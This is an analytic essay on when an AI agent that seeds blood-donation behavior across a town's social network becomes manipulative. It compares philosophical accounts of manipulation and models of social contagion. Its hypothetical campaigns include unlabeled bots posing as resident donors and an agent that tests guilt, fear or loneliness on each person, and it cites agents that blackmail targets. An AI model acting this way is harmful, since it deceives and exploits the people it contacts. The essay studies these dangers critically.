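# When an AI agent that seeds prosocial behavior across a network becomes manipulative

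## The question and a campaign to test it on

Seeding is a way to change a population's behavior by approaching a few of its members and relying on people's influence on one another to spread the change. Companies can use it to promote a product, and health services can use it to encourage a habit. Until recently, people did all the work of finding out who knew whom, deciding whom to visit and thinking of something to say. AI systems can now do parts of that work.

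A seeding campaign can have an aim that hardly anyone objects to, such as recruiting more blood donors or vaccinating more children. This makes the moral question harder to see, because the usual reasons for distrusting an influence campaign (somebody is selling something or wants votes) don't apply. The question is when the campaign's method is legitimate persuasion, when it is manipulation, and whether the good aim makes any difference.

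### The basic terms

Researchers use "social network" to mean a set of people and the ties between them. In an office of forty people, those ties include who eats lunch with whom and who asks whom for help with the printer. Facebook records part of many people's networks, but the ties don't depend on it.

Prosocial behavior is voluntary action that benefits others, such as giving blood, returning a lost wallet or getting a flu shot before visiting a newborn. A town that fined people for refusing to give blood might fill its blood bank, but donations made to avoid the fine would be compliance rather than prosocial behavior, because they wouldn't be voluntary.

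A seed is a person whom a campaign approaches first in the hope that others will copy or learn from them. For example, a gym might give a popular regular a free month, hoping she will bring her friends. If those friends join without the gym contacting them, that is spillover, the effect of an intervention on people who did not receive it.

Blood donation offers a fairly clean measurement of spillover. In *Spillovers of Prosocial Motivation*, Bruhin, Goette and colleagues (2019) studied 5,053 pairs of registered donors in Zurich who shared a street address. Everyone in the sample got a letter inviting them to a blood drive. Two days before the drive, if a blood type was running short, the blood service phoned a random subset of the donors who had it and asked them to come. The call raised the recipient's chance of donating by about 11 percentage points, from a base of roughly 30%, and the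 other donor's chance by 5 points. They estimate that 46% of the push passes from one donor to the other, 46% of that passes back, and so on, which gives a total effect of 1 + 0.46 + 0.46² + … = 1/(1 − 0.46), or about 1.85 times the original push.

Why the second person responds is less clear. News of the shortage doesn't seem to explain it, since people whose own blood could not have helped with that shortage responded just as much. Bruhin and colleagues mention the pleasure of going together, a shared car ride, concern for one's image and peer pressure, but they cannot tell these apart from their data. The same 5 points could therefore come from something innocent or from something that might raise ethical concerns. The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to looser ties, because about 74% of the pairs were a man and a woman, many of them presumably couples, and everyone in the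 sample had given blood before.

Social proof is the tendency to treat what others do as evidence of what is right or sensible. Someone in a strange city who picks the full restaurant over the empty one is relying on it, and that's usually reasonable, because the other diners may know something about the food. But if the owner has hired them to sit there, their presence is no evidence about the food, and the visitor can't tell from the street that they were hired.

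An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions and adjusting them based on the results. An ordinary chatbot asked to help with a school reunion drafts the invitation, whereas an agent finds the addresses, writes to everyone, books the room and follows up with people who haven't answered. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, counted a product as an agent only if it worked with little human oversight, broke a broad goal into smaller ones, acted on the outside world through software tools, and coped with incomplete instructions.

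### Persuasion, coercion and the ground between

Suppose a nurse wants a resident to give blood. She can tell him that the hospital is short of his blood type, how long a donation takes and what the risks are, and leave him to think it over. This is rational persuasion, which influences people by giving them reasons and evidence they can inspect and reject. If his employer threatened to fire him unless he donated, that would be coercion, which doesn't impair his judgment but makes the consequences of refusing too severe.

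A great deal of influence fits neither description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) describes a medical ethics case in which a physician makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that he needs it, but agrees in order to stay on good terms with the doctor. The doctor has made no serious threat and has given no reason that bears on the patient's health. The same entry lists ten everyday tactics that people commonly call manipulative, including guilt trips, peer pressure and playing up something the target fears, but notes that some may not be manipulative, depending on the details. For example, it may be fair to make someone feel guilty about a plan that is seriously wrong.

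As a working definition, manipulation is influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion and that wrongs its target or misleads their judgment. Philosophers disagree about whether its defining feature is hiddenness, trickery or pressure, and Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, holds that there is still no broad philosophical theory of it. In work on AI risk, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes manipulation as influencing someone toward a goal without their full awareness or understanding, but adds that researchers dispute how to separate it from legitimate influence.

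### What an AI agent adds to a health campaign

The Zurich phone call is a good example of an ordinary campaign. The blood service randomly selected people from a list of those it already knew and used the same script for everybody. It had no map of who influenced whom, and it didn't change the script based on whether it worked.

Some of the choosing was automated several years ago. Facebook has a tool that notifies people who sign up about nearby chances to give blood. *Matching Algorithms for Blood Donation* (McElfresh, Kroer and colleagues, 2021) describes a model trained on past notices to predict how likely a given user was to act on a given opportunity, using such things as age, city, distance and number of Facebook friends. An algorithm then decided which notice to send to whom. In a pilot with real users, the share who took some action rose from 3.7% to 3.9%. "Action" here means steps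 like setting a reminder or calling a blood bank, since Facebook can't see who donates. The gain per person is small, though the tool had more than 85 million registered users at the time. The algorithm was also much narrower than an agent, because it only matched people who had signed up with opportunities that already existed, and didn't compose appeals or try to influence anyone's friends.

An agent could take over the remaining steps as well. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest list of them. It describes groups of AI agents that map the ties in a community, fit their appeals to its beliefs, run thousands of invented personas, test small variations of a message and keep the most effective ones, and work around the clock. Without the malice and the invented personas, most of this would be useful to a blood service. The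 service could choose which 200 people to call first, write to each of them differently, run several bots (accounts that software operates) in the town's online groups, and change its approach on Tuesday night if Monday's message got little response.

AI systems already contact individuals on a large scale. ICT&health's *When no one calls, AI does* (2026) describes one that phones tens of thousands of older people every day, asks how they are, reminds them to take their medicines and analyzes their answers. Schroeder and colleagues are largely projecting the full combination of capabilities from separate advances, and *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) makes a similar assessment more than a year later. Memory, planning, consistent personas and communication between agents are all emerging, but wide deployment of fully autonomous swarms remains unproven.

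Another difference, according to Bengio and colleagues, is that an agent can act as well as write. It can research a person, buy products and deal with third parties. Their examples are an agent that orders presents for its targets and one that blackmails them. In a donation drive, milder actions seem more relevant, such as looking up whose mother recently needed a transfusion or asking a resident's friend to recommend donating.

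### Five ways to double the donors

Imagine a town of 10,000 adults in which 4% give blood each year. The local blood service assigns an AI agent to raise that share to 8% and allows it 200 seeds. The need is real. In *American Red Cross declares national blood supply crisis*, Roe (2026) reported in July that type O-positive blood on California's Central Coast had fallen below a one-day supply. Donation is safe for those who qualify, and anyone in the town can say no.

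The town's starting figure of 400 donors is realistic. According to America's Blood Centers' *U.S. Blood Donation Statistics and Public Messaging Guide* (2026), about 3% of Americans old enough to donate do so in a given year. The target of 800 is steep. Centers also turn some people away (14.2% of those who came in 2023, most often for low hemoglobin), so about 470 more people would have to come in to add 400 donors.

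Even if all 200 seeds were new donors and every one of them gave blood, the town would reach only 600, and each seed would still have to bring one other person on average. That response is unrealistic. If the seeds responded as the Zurich donors did to their phone call, there would be 22 extra donors among the seeds and 10 among the people they live with. The comparison is rough because the Zurich call concerned a single blood drive and went to people who had donated before. Still, 32 is far below the 400 needed, and an agent that keeps whatever raises the count would probably go beyond polite requests fairly soon.

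Here are five campaigns it might run.

- Version A: The agent asks residents which of their neighbors others listen to. It openly invites the people they name, and tells them why it chose them.
- Version B: The agent picks the same kind of people from phone and social-media data. It invites them too, and tells no one how it chose.
- Version C: Bots with a clear label post in the town's online groups. They thank donors and report true local figures.
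- Version D: Bots without a label post in the same groups, posing as residents who have donated.
- Version E: The agent tells everyone that it is an AI agent working for the blood service, and it says nothing false. It tries different appeals on each resident until it has learned whether guilt, fear or loneliness moves that person.

A and B can use the same invitation, perhaps even with the same 200 people, but they differ in two ways. In A, the agent learns who matters to whom from neighbors who know what the information is for, while in B it learns this from data that people produced while doing something else. The seeds in A also know why the agent picked them. Either difference can occur without the other, since an agent could use phone data and disclose it, or get names from neighbors and not tell the seeds. Anyone who objects to B should therefore be able to say which difference they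 object to.

C drops the hidden selection and instead tries to influence what residents believe about one another. It uses social proof, with true figures and an honest label. At the outset, however, the true figure is that 96% of the town does not give blood, which could as easily put people off. An agent that adjusts to results would learn to report the street where donations went up and leave out the street where they didn't, even though every number it gave would be correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the general worry that choosing which accurate facts to present might still be manipulative. C therefore covers a range, from a plain monthly tally to much more selective reporting.

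In D the bots carry no label and pose as neighbors who have donated. Everything they post about the shortage and the safety of donating may be true, but the posts are false about who is speaking and what they have done. As with the hired diners, a resident who reads ten posts about a quick and painless visit to the donation center is misled, believing that ten neighbors wrote them when none did. An intermediate case is a bot that carries no label but doesn't claim to be anyone in particular. This isn't unusual, since Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the product is an AI for 21 of the 30 agents they examined.

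E removes the falsehood and the disguise, but adds a search for the appeal that works on each person. One resident gets a message about a child waiting for a transfusion and the 9,600 adults who stayed home. A widower hears that the donation room has coffee and people to talk to, which is true, and he might well enjoy it. The notice that an AI agent is writing needn't explain how the agent chooses its appeals. A resident can therefore know that she is hearing from an AI agent without knowing that it tried fear on her twice before settling on guilt.

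Schroeder and colleagues write that ethical constraints bar prosocial actors from deception, impersonation and the emotional exploitation of human biases. D involves deception and impersonation. Whether E involves emotional exploitation depends on what counts as exploiting an emotion rather than appealing to one.

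## Philosophical accounts of manipulation

Version D of the blood drive is an easy case because it relies on lies, with bots posing as neighbors. In the other versions every statement can be true, so whether they are manipulative depends on what manipulation is. Philosophers have offered four main answers: influence that someone hides, influence by someone who doesn't care whether it gives people reasons, an attempt to put people into a faulty state of mind, and influence that bypasses their reason. All four cover the ordinary con artist, but they give different results for guilt trips, peer pressure and true facts chosen for their effect. A donation campaign could easily use all three.

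### Hidden influence

In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as imposing a hidden influence on another person's decision-making. They contrast it with rational persuasion and coercion, which both happen in the open. If a nurse persuades a resident to give blood, or his employer threatens to fire him unless he does, the resident knows what is going on and can take it into account. Manipulated people can't, because they don't know that someone is steering them or don't understand how.

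Susser and colleagues make their best case with two stories about a man who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. In one, his friends put the finest martinis in front of him. In the other, different friends hear that he plans to spend the evening drinking and post articles about the calories in alcohol where he is likely to see them. He reads the articles and stays sober. Susser and colleagues hold that only the friends who posted the articles manipulated him, even though they led him to a decision that he himself considers better. He knew about the temptation and could resist it, but he didn't know about the plan behind the articles and would feel played if he found out later.

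Not every influence that people are unaware of can count as hidden, since nobody knows everything that affects their choices. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein asks whether a government that requires graphic warnings on cigarette packs must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues answer that it needn't, because smokers can guess roughly why the pictures are there. But if the alcohol lobby had paid officials to require the pictures, hoping to move people from smoking to drinking, the same pictures would be a hidden influence, because they would undermine an assumption that people can usually rely on. This makes Version B look worse, because a resident who gets an invitation from the blood service will probably assume that it writes to everybody or to past donors, not that an agent searched phone data to find out who copies her.

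On this account, the only strictly necessary condition for manipulation is that the influence is intentionally hidden. Manipulators usually exploit a weakness, and targeting one person's particular weakness makes the manipulation worse. True information can also be manipulative. Minnesota once told its citizens that 90% of them paid their taxes, in order to get the other 10% to pay. Susser and colleagues call this plausibly manipulative, depending on how the state conveyed it, because the purpose may have been hidden. Version C's bots would be less likely to count as manipulative if they said openly that they were posting their tally to encourage donation.

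In *(Online) Manipulation*, the Delft philosopher Klenk replies that much manipulation is done openly. He borrows a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, in which Janice has booked a trip to New York that her father considers too dangerous. All weekend he tells her that she will make her parents sick with fear, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. She may know exactly what he is doing. In a case from Moti Gorin, an employee is competing for a promotion with a recovering alcoholic. He drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and does not hide his hope that she will relapse.

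Susser and colleagues had considered such cases and denied that they are manipulation. They argue that if Janice can't resist, her father has coerced her, and if she can, she has acted on a bad reason. In a companion paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) suggest that an open guilt trip is usually one that the manipulator tried and failed to hide. These replies seem weak. Janice's father took none of her options away, so "coercion" doesn't fit, and he may never have tried to hide anything. Calling her guilt a bad reason also ignores his part in causing it.

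The dispute matters for version E, where the agent searches for the appeal that works on each resident. If hiddenness is the problem, the agent could fix it by telling the widower that it had tried three appeals on him and that the appeal to loneliness worked best. If Klenk is right, the agent might still be manipulating him after telling him this.

Klenk adds that hiddenness isn't sufficient for manipulation either. A patient may not notice how a nurse assisting at an operation influences him, even though the nurse isn't hiding the influence or manipulating him. This example counts against the simple claim that manipulation is hidden influence, but not against the account by Susser and colleagues, which requires that someone intend to hide the influence.

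His deeper objection is that if manipulation must stay hidden to count, a car salesman who appeals to a buyer's pride is not manipulating a buyer who sees through the appeal, even by luck. Whether manipulation occurred would then depend on the target, when it should depend on the manipulator. This view also suggests that the remedy for manipulation is to train the public to spot it rather than to restrain the people doing it. Susser and colleagues do hold that manipulation exists only where it succeeds, but they also define "manipulative practices" as strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. This second concept is more useful for judging a campaign, because an agent that sends covert appeals to 10,000 people is engaged in a manipulative practice even if many of them see through it.

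### Indifference to reasons

Klenk's own view is that people act manipulatively if they want someone to do, think or feel something and choose a method without caring whether it shows that person any reasons to do so. He compares this with bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, where the speaker doesn't care whether what he says is true.

Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, turns the idea into a counterfactual test. If the influencer's method had revealed no reasons to the target, a persuader would have chosen a different method, while a manipulator would have used it anyway. One of his examples, adapted from Gorin, is a politician who doesn't care about the environment at all but gives voters good arguments for protecting it, only because arguments win votes. She tells them nothing false and appeals to their reason, yet many people would feel that she is manipulating them.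 This is probably the best case for the account, since it's hard to explain otherwise. The test also counts guilt trips and peer pressure as manipulation, whether or not anyone hides them.

The second condition is that the chosen method would in fact reveal reasons, and influence that fails either condition is manipulative. Taken literally, this means a nurse who sincerely tries to explain the risks of donating but does it badly is manipulative. Klenk can't want that result, so the counterfactual test is better on its own.

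A picture or a display of emotion can reveal a reason without presenting an argument, if it helps people recognize a reason they have. A photograph of a transfusion ward could therefore be non-manipulative if the blood service chose it because it shows what a donation is for. The influencer also doesn't have to care about everybody's wider goals, so a marketer who puts up a poster listing a new drug's actual benefits need not be manipulating anyone.

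Klenk first called this kind of influence "careless". *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) changed the term to "indifferent" because "careless" suggested laziness, and a skilled manipulator may plan with great care. The manipulator is indifferent only to whether the method reveals reasons.

To see how the test works in practice, take the meditation app Headspace, which Klenk discusses. It sends users reminders to be mindful. Would its designers have chosen those reminders even if they gave users no reason to meditate, say because they keep people opening the app? If so, the reminders are manipulative. (Klenk's paper gives the opposite answer at this point, which contradicts his definition and looks like a slip.)

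An obvious objection to Klenk's account is that it makes nearly everything manipulation. Klenk accepts that very many economic transactions would count, because sellers rarely aim to reveal the buyer's reasons. Parents of small children, lovers and bantering friends would often count too. He replies that "manipulative" isn't a moral verdict, and that manipulation is wrong only where the context calls for persuasion. That is consistent, but a town that used his account to establish that its blood service's campaign was manipulative would still need a separate theory of when the service owes people reasons to judge whether it had done wrong.

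The worry is greater for an AI agent told to double the number of donors, because it picks whatever raises the count. Even version A's honest invitation might then be manipulative, since the agent would have dropped it for anything that worked better. Klenk says a key challenge for his view is the risk of classing too many generative AI systems as manipulative.

The agent's design may avoid this problem. Suppose the blood service approves only messages that give residents a real reason to donate, and lets the agent choose the most effective of those. A message that revealed no reasons would not have been sent, so the campaign plausibly passes the counterfactual test, even though the agent aims only to raise the count. Whether it passes would depend on how strictly the service enforced the limit.

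### Faulty beliefs, desires and emotions

Robert Noggle's account, which Klenk considers the most influential, defines manipulation by the state of mind the manipulator is trying to produce. In the 1996 definition that Klenk quotes, manipulative action is an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. Ideally, beliefs are true, people want what they have reason to want, and their emotions suit the situation. Noggle compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, which the manipulator moves away from their proper settings. Whether an act is manipulative depends on which settings the manipulator believes are right for the target, just as whether a statement is a lie depends on whether the speaker believes it is false.

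The account works best for emotions, where it separates appropriate from inappropriate ones more directly than the other accounts do. It is appropriate to fear a real shortage, but not one that the agent has exaggerated. Someone who promised to donate and forgot might fairly feel a little guilty. A woman who stayed home because she is anemic has nothing to feel guilty about, and an agent that knows this and tries to make her feel guilty anyway is manipulating her, even if it does so openly.

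However, the account doesn't count Janice's father as manipulative, because in Barnhill's story he sincerely thinks that his daughter *ought* to feel extremely guilty, so he isn't trying to give her an emotion that he regards as faulty. It would also clear a blood service whose staff sincerely believed that everyone who doesn't donate should feel terrible. This is a serious gap for judging prosocial campaigns, because their organizers may well believe something similar. Barnhill's own version of the account replaces the manipulator's opinion with the target's actual self-interest, which helps with zealots. But it has trouble with blood donation, which is meant to benefit someone else.

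Klenk objects instead that some manipulation doesn't seem to aim at producing a faulty state. In one example, Taylor, who hates drinking, finds a cheap room in a fraternity with a heavy drinking culture and joins in because he feels he must to keep the room. He may be right about that, and it's reasonable to want a cheap room, so it isn't clear what faulty state his housemates are trying to produce. The politician with the good environmental arguments isn't trying to produce one either, and neither is a school cafeteria manager who places healthy food where pupils are most likely to take it, which Klenk also considers manipulative.

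One response, which Klenk attributes to Marcia Baron, is to recognize two kinds of manipulation, trickery and pressure. Klenk objects that this gives up the simplicity of Noggle's idea and that nobody has properly analyzed pressure. The two-part account might still be more useful for judging a campaign, because peer pressure is too central to seeding to leave out.

### Bypassing reason

On a more familiar view, manipulation works by getting around a person's reason. Susser and colleagues quote Allen Wood, who says manipulative behavior influences choices in ways that "circumvent or subvert" rational decision-making. On Sunstein's milder version, an influence is manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage or appeal to someone's capacity for reflection and deliberation. Subliminal messages are the clearest example, since viewers get no chance to think about them.

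Gorin's politician is again the strongest counterexample to the idea that manipulation always bypasses reason. She wins votes by appealing to people's reason with good arguments, so anyone who thinks she manipulates the voters has to give up that idea.

Sunstein's account also covers too much. A passenger who shouts at a driver to brake isn't engaging his powers of reflection, but nobody would call her manipulative. Sunstein can reply that the shout engages them sufficiently, given the hurry, but deciding what counts as sufficient then requires a moral judgment. Susser and colleagues show why this is a problem using one of Sunstein's own examples, in which he allows that hidden manipulation might be justified to save a kidnapping victim. If it is justified, then the rescuers presumably engaged the kidnapper's reason as much as they needed to, so by Sunstein's definition they didn't manipulate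 him. Susser and colleagues prefer to say that the rescuers did manipulate him, and that doing so causes a real harm that can be worth it.

### Advertising, fundraiser music and tact

An account that classified ordinary decency as manipulation would be useless for judging a campaign. Advertising, music at a fundraiser and tact are good test cases because most people accept at least some of each.

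On the hidden-influence account, ordinary advertisements are not manipulative because everyone knows what they are for, but showing a celebrity casually holding the product in a film may be. On Klenk's account, a great deal of advertising is manipulative, though not necessarily wrong. Noggle's account has the odd implication that the same soda commercial is manipulative if the advertiser thinks people have no reason to want the soda, but not if he loves it himself.

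Suppose a pianist plays something sad while a patient speaks at a fundraising dinner for the blood service. The guests can hear the music and know roughly why it's there, so nothing is hidden. But the music doesn't engage their deliberation, so a strict bypassing account would condemn it, which seems too harsh. For Klenk, it would matter whether the organizers hired the pianist to help the guests take in the story or because they had heard that sad music makes people give more money. Noggle's account seems to draw the line most sensibly, since it holds that the organizers go wrong if they want the guests to feel more than the organizers themselves think the story warrants.

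Tact causes more trouble for the hidden-influence account. Suppose a nurse waits until a nervous man has eaten before she asks him to donate blood, and steers the conversation away from needles without letting him notice. If intending to hide an influence is enough for manipulation, she is manipulating him. In their companion paper, Susser and colleagues include the exploitation of weaknesses in their definition, and they distinguish influences that exploit a weakness from those that help to correct it. Under that definition the nurse might not be manipulating him, since a calmer man can think about the request more clearly. Klenk's test rules out manipulation more directly, provided that she chose the gentle approach to help him think clearly.

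An account of manipulation can also be too narrow. Suppose a town published the names of everyone who hadn't given blood and said it was doing so to embarrass them. On the hidden-influence account this isn't manipulation, because the town hides nothing. Susser and colleagues accept results of this kind. Uber's app lines up a driver's next ride before the current one ends, and they judge that drivers may feel pressured by this but probably not tricked. They leave open that the practice is wrong for some other reason. Their position is fair, but it means a campaign can treat people badly without counting as manipulative.

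### Manipulation without intention

The blood service asked its agent to find donors and never mentioned guilt. If the agent discovers that guilt works on one particular woman, it isn't obvious that anyone intended to manipulate her. Susser and colleagues count influence as manipulation only if it is intentional, because people expect accidents and natural causes, but not deliberate meddling, to shape their choices. On a strict reading, version E might fall outside their definition because no human planned the meddling.

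Baron and Kate Manne have both argued that even people can manipulate unintentionally, and Klenk thinks his account explains why. People sulk or act charming because they badly want something, without planning it as a strategy.

For machines, Klenk replaces intention with function in *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (Cardiff University, 2024). The influence must not be accidental. YouTube's recommender system offers a viewer one video rather than another because it optimizes for engagement, whether or not anyone at the company wanted that viewer to see it. Similarly, a subscription that is hard to cancel has the function of locking customers in, even if nobody can trace the design to one person's plan. The function of the blood service's agent is to produce donors, so its use of guilt is not accidental either.

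*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) breaks the problem into incentives, intent, covertness and harm. It proposes that a system is manipulative if it acts *as if* it were pursuing an incentive to change a person intentionally and covertly, so applying the definition doesn't require settling whether the system has a mind. Version E has such an incentive, because its score improves when residents change. Its switch from fear to guilt after fear has failed looks a lot like planning. The influence is also covert, because the resident doesn't know about these trials. Harm is one of the four factors but not part of the definition, so a campaign that left everyone better off could still count as manipulative. Like the hidden-influence account, the definition has the weakness of excluding an open guilt trip, because it requires covertness.

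Klenk has also raised the more radical possibility that most AI systems can't aim to reveal reasons because they don't grasp what a reason is. Nearly all influence by machines would then be manipulative. The premise is less plausible now that language models can explain in detail the case for and against giving blood. Still, an agent that can state reasons may send a particular message only because similar messages worked before.

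### Working definitions for AI systems

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) define manipulation as influencing a person's decisions by deliberately circumventing or weakening their capacity to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. This is mainly a bypassing account, but they add that manipulation leaves the target in what Noggle calls a faulty mental state, and they cite both Klenk and Susser and colleagues in support. Unlike Klenk, they treat manipulation as harmful in itself. They call this "process harm" and distinguish it from "outcome harm", which depends on whether the person ends up worse off.

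The measure of process harm is how often a model's replies contain any of eight cues. The cues are appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises, false urgency or scarcity, pressure to conform, maligning outsiders, making people doubt their surroundings, and making people doubt their own perception. A second language model reads the replies and marks the cues.

The wording of each cue's definition affects which messages count. An appeal to fear counts only if it exaggerates or invents a danger, much as on Noggle's account. The definition of an appeal to guilt has no such limit, and includes making people feel that they are acting badly by *not* doing something. A truthful warning about low stocks of O-positive blood would therefore not count as an appeal to fear, while an equally truthful reminder of a broken promise to donate might count as an appeal to guilt. The model that does the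 marking was about 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on a set built to include difficult ones.

The list omits concealment. In the experiments, the model pursued a goal that it kept from the participants, yet a reply could hide that goal and contain none of the eight cues. Counting cues would miss the one feature that Susser and colleagues consider necessary for manipulation. It would also miss much of what is wrong with version D, where the main lie is about who is speaking. Because the cues are in the text of a reply, they also can't show how an agent chose the people it contacted. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that tests of one-to-one conversations only partly address the manipulation of groups.

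The International AI Safety Report defines manipulation by the target's lack of full awareness or understanding, which is closer to the view of manipulation as hidden influence. The definition covers concealment, and it is easier to apply to AI systems because it doesn't mention intention. But it leaves out guilt trips and peer pressure that people fully understand. It may also cover too much, because hardly any smokers fully understand why a picture of a diseased lung affects them. Susser and colleagues dealt with that problem by asking what people can reliably assume, but the report's one-line definition includes no similar test.

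Because of these gaps, a blood service that only counted cues could approve version B, which secretly uses phone data. If it only asked whether residents understood what was happening to them, it could approve the public list of people who hadn't donated.

### Four questions for any campaign

Each account suggests a question that an outsider could ask about a campaign.

- Hidden influence: Would people be surprised to learn who is influencing them, how, or to what end? The organizers could find out by telling some of them afterwards.
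- Indifference: Would the campaign have used the same method if it had given people no reason to act? For an AI agent, the best evidence is probably its record of the messages it tried and dropped, and why.
- Faulty states: Is the campaign trying to make anyone believe, want or feel something that its own organizers consider false or out of proportion?
- Bypassing: Would the method still work on someone who stopped to think it over?

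## Models of how behavior spreads and how seeds are chosen

The blood service's agent can approach 200 people in a town of 10,000 adults, and the number of ways to choose them has more than 400 digits. It can't test them all, so it needs a model of how donating spreads from one person to another. The choice of model greatly affects how the agent will treat people. If one donor is enough to win over a friend, the agent should spread its seeds across the town, and choosing them carefully may not help much. If people wait until several friends have donated, it does better to concentrate its seeds in a few circles of friends, so that several friends influence the same person.

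### Simple and complex contagion

Researchers use "contagion" for anything that passes between people by contact, such as a cold, a rumor or a habit. In a simple contagion, contact with one adopter can be enough. For example, someone can repeat a soccer score after hearing it from one colleague. In a complex contagion, people adopt only after reinforcement from several adopters. Centola and Macy (2007) argued in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* that costly, risky or controversial behavior often spreads this way. A person's adoption threshold is the number or share of their contacts who must adopt first.

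Whether a contagion is simple depends on how many people must influence someone, not on how many times they must do it. Suppose each conversation with a donor has a 5% chance of persuading a certain resident. After ten conversations with the same donor, the chance that she has agreed is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. This is still a simple contagion, because one persistent neighbor can persuade her. If she has a threshold of two, she won't agree however often that neighbor asks, but she will once a second donor asks too.

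Centola and Macy give four reasons why people might need several sources. Some actions, such as strikes, are only worthwhile when others join in. Some claims lack credibility until several people confirm them. Doctors, for example, were reluctant to adopt medical innovations until they saw colleagues using them. People may also wait until an action seems legitimate to avoid being shunned, and emotions can build up in a crowd. Credibility and legitimacy seem the most relevant to blood donation, and they are morally quite different. A resident who waits for two donors because she wants independent evidence that donating is safe is using social proof sensibly, while one who holds out until it becomes embarrassing not to donate is giving in to pressure. A model with a threshold of two represents both residents the same way, so it can't show whether a campaign that works is also respectful.

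It also matters whether the threshold is a number or a share. With a share, people who haven't adopted the behavior also influence the decision, as when someone decides whether to use a trash can on a street where most people litter. In a town where 4% of people give blood, a resident with 50 local contacts knows two donors on average. That is enough to meet a threshold of two people, but a threshold of 10% would require five.

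### A ring of 100 people

Centola and Macy begin with people arranged in a ring. In a small version that is easy to work out by hand, 100 people form a circle, each tied to the two nearest people on each side. In every round, anyone with enough adopting contacts adopts, and adopters never stop. An organizer has two seeds to place.

With a threshold of 1, a group of adopters grows by two people at each end per round. Two adjacent seeds form one group, which adds four people per round and reaches the other 98 in 25 rounds. Two seeds on opposite sides of the ring form two groups, which together add eight people per round and reach everyone in 13 rounds.

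With a threshold of 2, adjacent seeds still spread the behavior to everyone. The next person on each side has ties to both seeds and adopts, but the person after that has a tie to only one of them and has to wait a round. The group of adopters therefore grows by one person on each side per round, and reaching everybody takes 49 rounds. With opposite seeds, nobody else adopts, because nobody has ties to both.

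| | Two adjacent seeds | Two opposite seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold 1 | Everyone adopts in 25 rounds | Everyone adopts in 13 rounds |
| Threshold 2 | Everyone adopts in 49 rounds | Nobody adopts except the seeds |

So the better placement for a simple contagion doesn't work for a complex one. The seeds don't have to be adjacent, though. Any two seeds up to four places apart share a contact and also reach everyone in 49 rounds, but at five places apart the behavior doesn't spread.

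The ring also shows why Centola and Macy disagreed with Mark Granovetter's idea of the "strength of weak ties". Granovetter pointed out that casual acquaintances often link distant parts of a network, so news travels fast through them. If one of the two adjacent seeds also knows somebody on the far side of the ring, a simple contagion also spreads from there. With a threshold of 2, this long tie does nothing by itself, since the person at the other end hears from only one adopter. Starting a second group there takes three ties, two to convert one person and a third to help convert that person's neighbor. Centola and Macy call the number of ties between two neighborhoods the width of the bridge.

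In their model, each long tie replaces a local one, which can block a contagion. On a ring where each person has four ties, a threshold-2 contagion needs every local tie. Removing one stops the contagion at that point, so it has to go the long way round, and removing a second elsewhere can cut off everyone in between. When each person has ten ties, 15 ties link each neighborhood to the next and the contagion needs only three of them, so some long ties can help.

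According to *Complex contagions* (2022), groups of contacts on sites like Facebook can form wide bridges across great distances. Wide bridges may also work in only one direction, as Tschofenig and Guilbeault found in *Emergent Directedness in Social Contagion* (2025) for many of the paths that complex contagions take. For example, if a woman knows two members of a choir and everyone has a threshold of 2, those two can convert her, but she can't convert the choir alone. An agent would therefore need more than a map of who knows whom to decide where to start.

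All of this assumes that nobody ever adopts below their threshold. Eckles, Mossel and colleagues (2018), in *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions*, relaxed that assumption and reached the opposite conclusion about long ties. Suppose that people on the ring usually need two adopting contacts but occasionally act after one. Sooner or later the person at the far end of a long tie adopts, then one of that person's neighbors does, and the behavior spreads from that pair under the usual two-contact rule. Even a small chance of adopting after one contact can therefore make long ties speed up the spread. Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2025), in *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off*, argue that clustered ties provide reinforcement and random ties provide reach, and that which kind of network spreads a behavior better depends on how readily people adopt and how much reinforcement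 adds. This seems right, and it implies that the ring's all-or-nothing results are extreme cases.

### Influence maximization

Influence maximization is the computational problem of choosing a fixed number of seeds so that as many people as possible adopt the behavior. *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* (Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos, 2003) studied it in two models that researchers still use.

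In the independent-cascade model, each person who adopts a behavior gets one chance to convince each contact who hasn't. The probability of success can differ from pair to pair.

In the linear-threshold model, each of a person's contacts has a weight, and the weights add up to at most 1. Each person's threshold is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and they adopt once the weights of their adopting contacts reach it. The random draw represents the organizer's ignorance of how hard each person is to convince. If every contact on the ring has a weight of 1/4, a person has a 25% chance of adopting after the first contact adopts, and each further adopter adds 25 percentage points. Despite its name, this model isn't complex contagion in Centola and Macy's sense, because one adopter can be enough and the second adds no more than the first.

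Both models have diminishing returns. If f(S) is the expected number of adopters from a set of seeds S, and T is a larger set that contains S, then adding a person v satisfies

f(S ∪ {v}) − f(S) ≥ f(T ∪ {v}) − f(T).

Kempe and colleagues prove this for cascades by imagining that the coin for every possible attempt is flipped in advance. They mark a tie as "live" if the attempt across it would succeed. A person adopts exactly when a path of live ties leads to them from some seed. A new seed therefore adds only the people it reaches whom no earlier seed reaches, and fewer such people remain as the number of seeds grows.

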